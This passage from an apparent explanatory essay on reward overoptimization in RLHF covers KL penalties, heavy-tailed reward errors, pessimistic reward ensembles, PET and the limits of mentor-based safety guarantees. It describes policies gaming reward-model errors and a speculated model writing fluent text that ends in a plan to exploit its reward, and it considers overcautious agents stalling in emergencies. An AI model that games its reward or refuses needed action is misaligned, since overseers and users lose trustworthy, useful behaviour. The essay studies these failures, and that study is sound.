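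$$\pi^*(x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the reference model's probability of answer $x$ and $r(x)$ is its reward. Suppose the reference model gives some bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 14 points compared with every other answer. With $\lambda$ at 1, more than half of the trained model's answers would be that one. With $\lambda$ at 2, the share is about 0.1 per cent, but the stronger penalty also halves the effect of every real improvement in the exponent.

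This penalty is much smaller for rare behaviour than conservative Q-learning's. If a policy always takes an action that makes up 1 per cent of the recorded data, the penalty is 99 under conservative Q-learning with $\alpha$ at 1, but 4.6 nats here.

Whether a gentle penalty is enough depends partly on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish *light-tailed* errors, where huge overestimates are extremely rare, from *heavy-tailed* ones, where they are merely uncommon. Suppose a policy moves 0.1 per cent of its probability to the most overrated trillionth of answers. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then about 0.02 nats. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $e^{-x}$ (light-tailed), the average reward rises by about 0.03. If the chance is $1/x^2$ (heavy-tailed), the average reward rises by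 at least 1,000, and choosing rarer answers raises it further while barely increasing the divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

The other approach makes the reward itself pessimistic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and scoring each answer by the lowest of their rewards, or by their average minus a multiple of their variance. In this example, the multiple is one half:

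| | Three reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0, 3.2, 9.0 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Answer B | 4.0, 4.2, 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The average favours A because one model overestimates it, while both pessimistic scores favour B. Taking the lowest score protects against an overestimate as long as at least one model doesn't share it. If all three models gave A a 9, every rule would choose A.

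Training several large reward models takes a lot of memory and computing, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for a way to estimate uncertainty that needs less of both. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives one shared model several small output layers and uses the lowest of their scores. However, these layers may make the same mistakes because they rely on the same internal features.

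Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use a single reward model and no reference penalty. Their method, PET, repeatedly draws several answers from a model that imitates the data and picks the one with the highest reward. It then adjusts the reward model to score the picked answers lower relative to typical ones, while still fitting the human comparisons. This is the same kind of contest as that between ATAC's critic and policy.

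On a standard task of summarising online posts, summaries chosen with the original reward model beat human-written ones 32.0 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent with PET. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy on the pessimistic reward without any penalty for leaving the reference model. The policy ended up far from the data and performed as well as or better than leading methods that use such a penalty. In a second task, writing film reviews, where the true reward was available, their policy scored significantly higher on it than the alternatives.

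These results suggest that distance from a reference model is a poor guide to danger. Xu and colleagues found good policies far from the reference model, and Cohen and colleagues found bad ones close to it. A 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed true reward rising and then falling as a model moved away from its starting point, so penalizing distance by the right amount can help. But PET's evidence comes from two narrow tasks, and its theory compares it only with policies that the data cover. Neither shows that a pessimistic reward would stop a more capable model from finding errors that the human comparisons don't reveal.

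Some common training methods limit the size of each change to a policy rather than its total distance from a trusted model. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* notes that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, restricts how far each update moves the policy from its previous version, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. One reply suggests that a penalty for diverging from a reference model mainly keeps sentences natural, so a model could still write fluent paragraphs that end in a plan to exploit its reward. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but it fits the example of the silent teacher, whose later silences Mixtral rated as highly probable.

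### What the guarantees take for granted

All of these methods treat the mentor's behaviour, or the record, as acceptable. Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers an unprecedented event only until somebody causes it. Adding mentors weakens the protection in one respect, because Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids only what *all* of its mentors avoid. A reference model trained on the writing of millions of people is a much weaker standard than a careful mentor.

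The guarantees also depend on what counts as a new event and who counts as its cause. In the example with the coin-tossing mentor, the event could be that an observer becomes 99 per cent sure the coin isn't fair. A fair coin would probably never cause this, but the agent's preference for heads makes it certain to happen eventually, whatever $\beta$ is. This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which covers only the step on which the event happens. With a high enough $\beta$, the agent will probably avoid the toss that finally convinces the observer, but its earlier tosses may have brought the observer so close to 99 per cent that an ordinary toss by the mentor is enough. A more serious event could happen in the same way, with the agent taking many small, familiar steps and the mentor taking the last one.

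Refusing to act can also do harm. Suppose a fire starts in the storeroom with the leaning shelf, and nobody there has ever seen a fire. Anything the robot does next, including waiting, is unprecedented. With a high enough $\beta$, every action has a worst-case value of zero, so the robot asks its mentor. Asking is sensible if the mentor knows about fires and answers in seconds. The theorem assumes that the mentor always supplies an action. The pessimistic imitator can also be left without an action, because its plausible models may disagree so much that it gives every action a probability of zero.

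Unprecedented situations will keep arising as the record grows. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from enormous datasets. A car that stopped on a motorway to ask for help each time would endanger its passengers.
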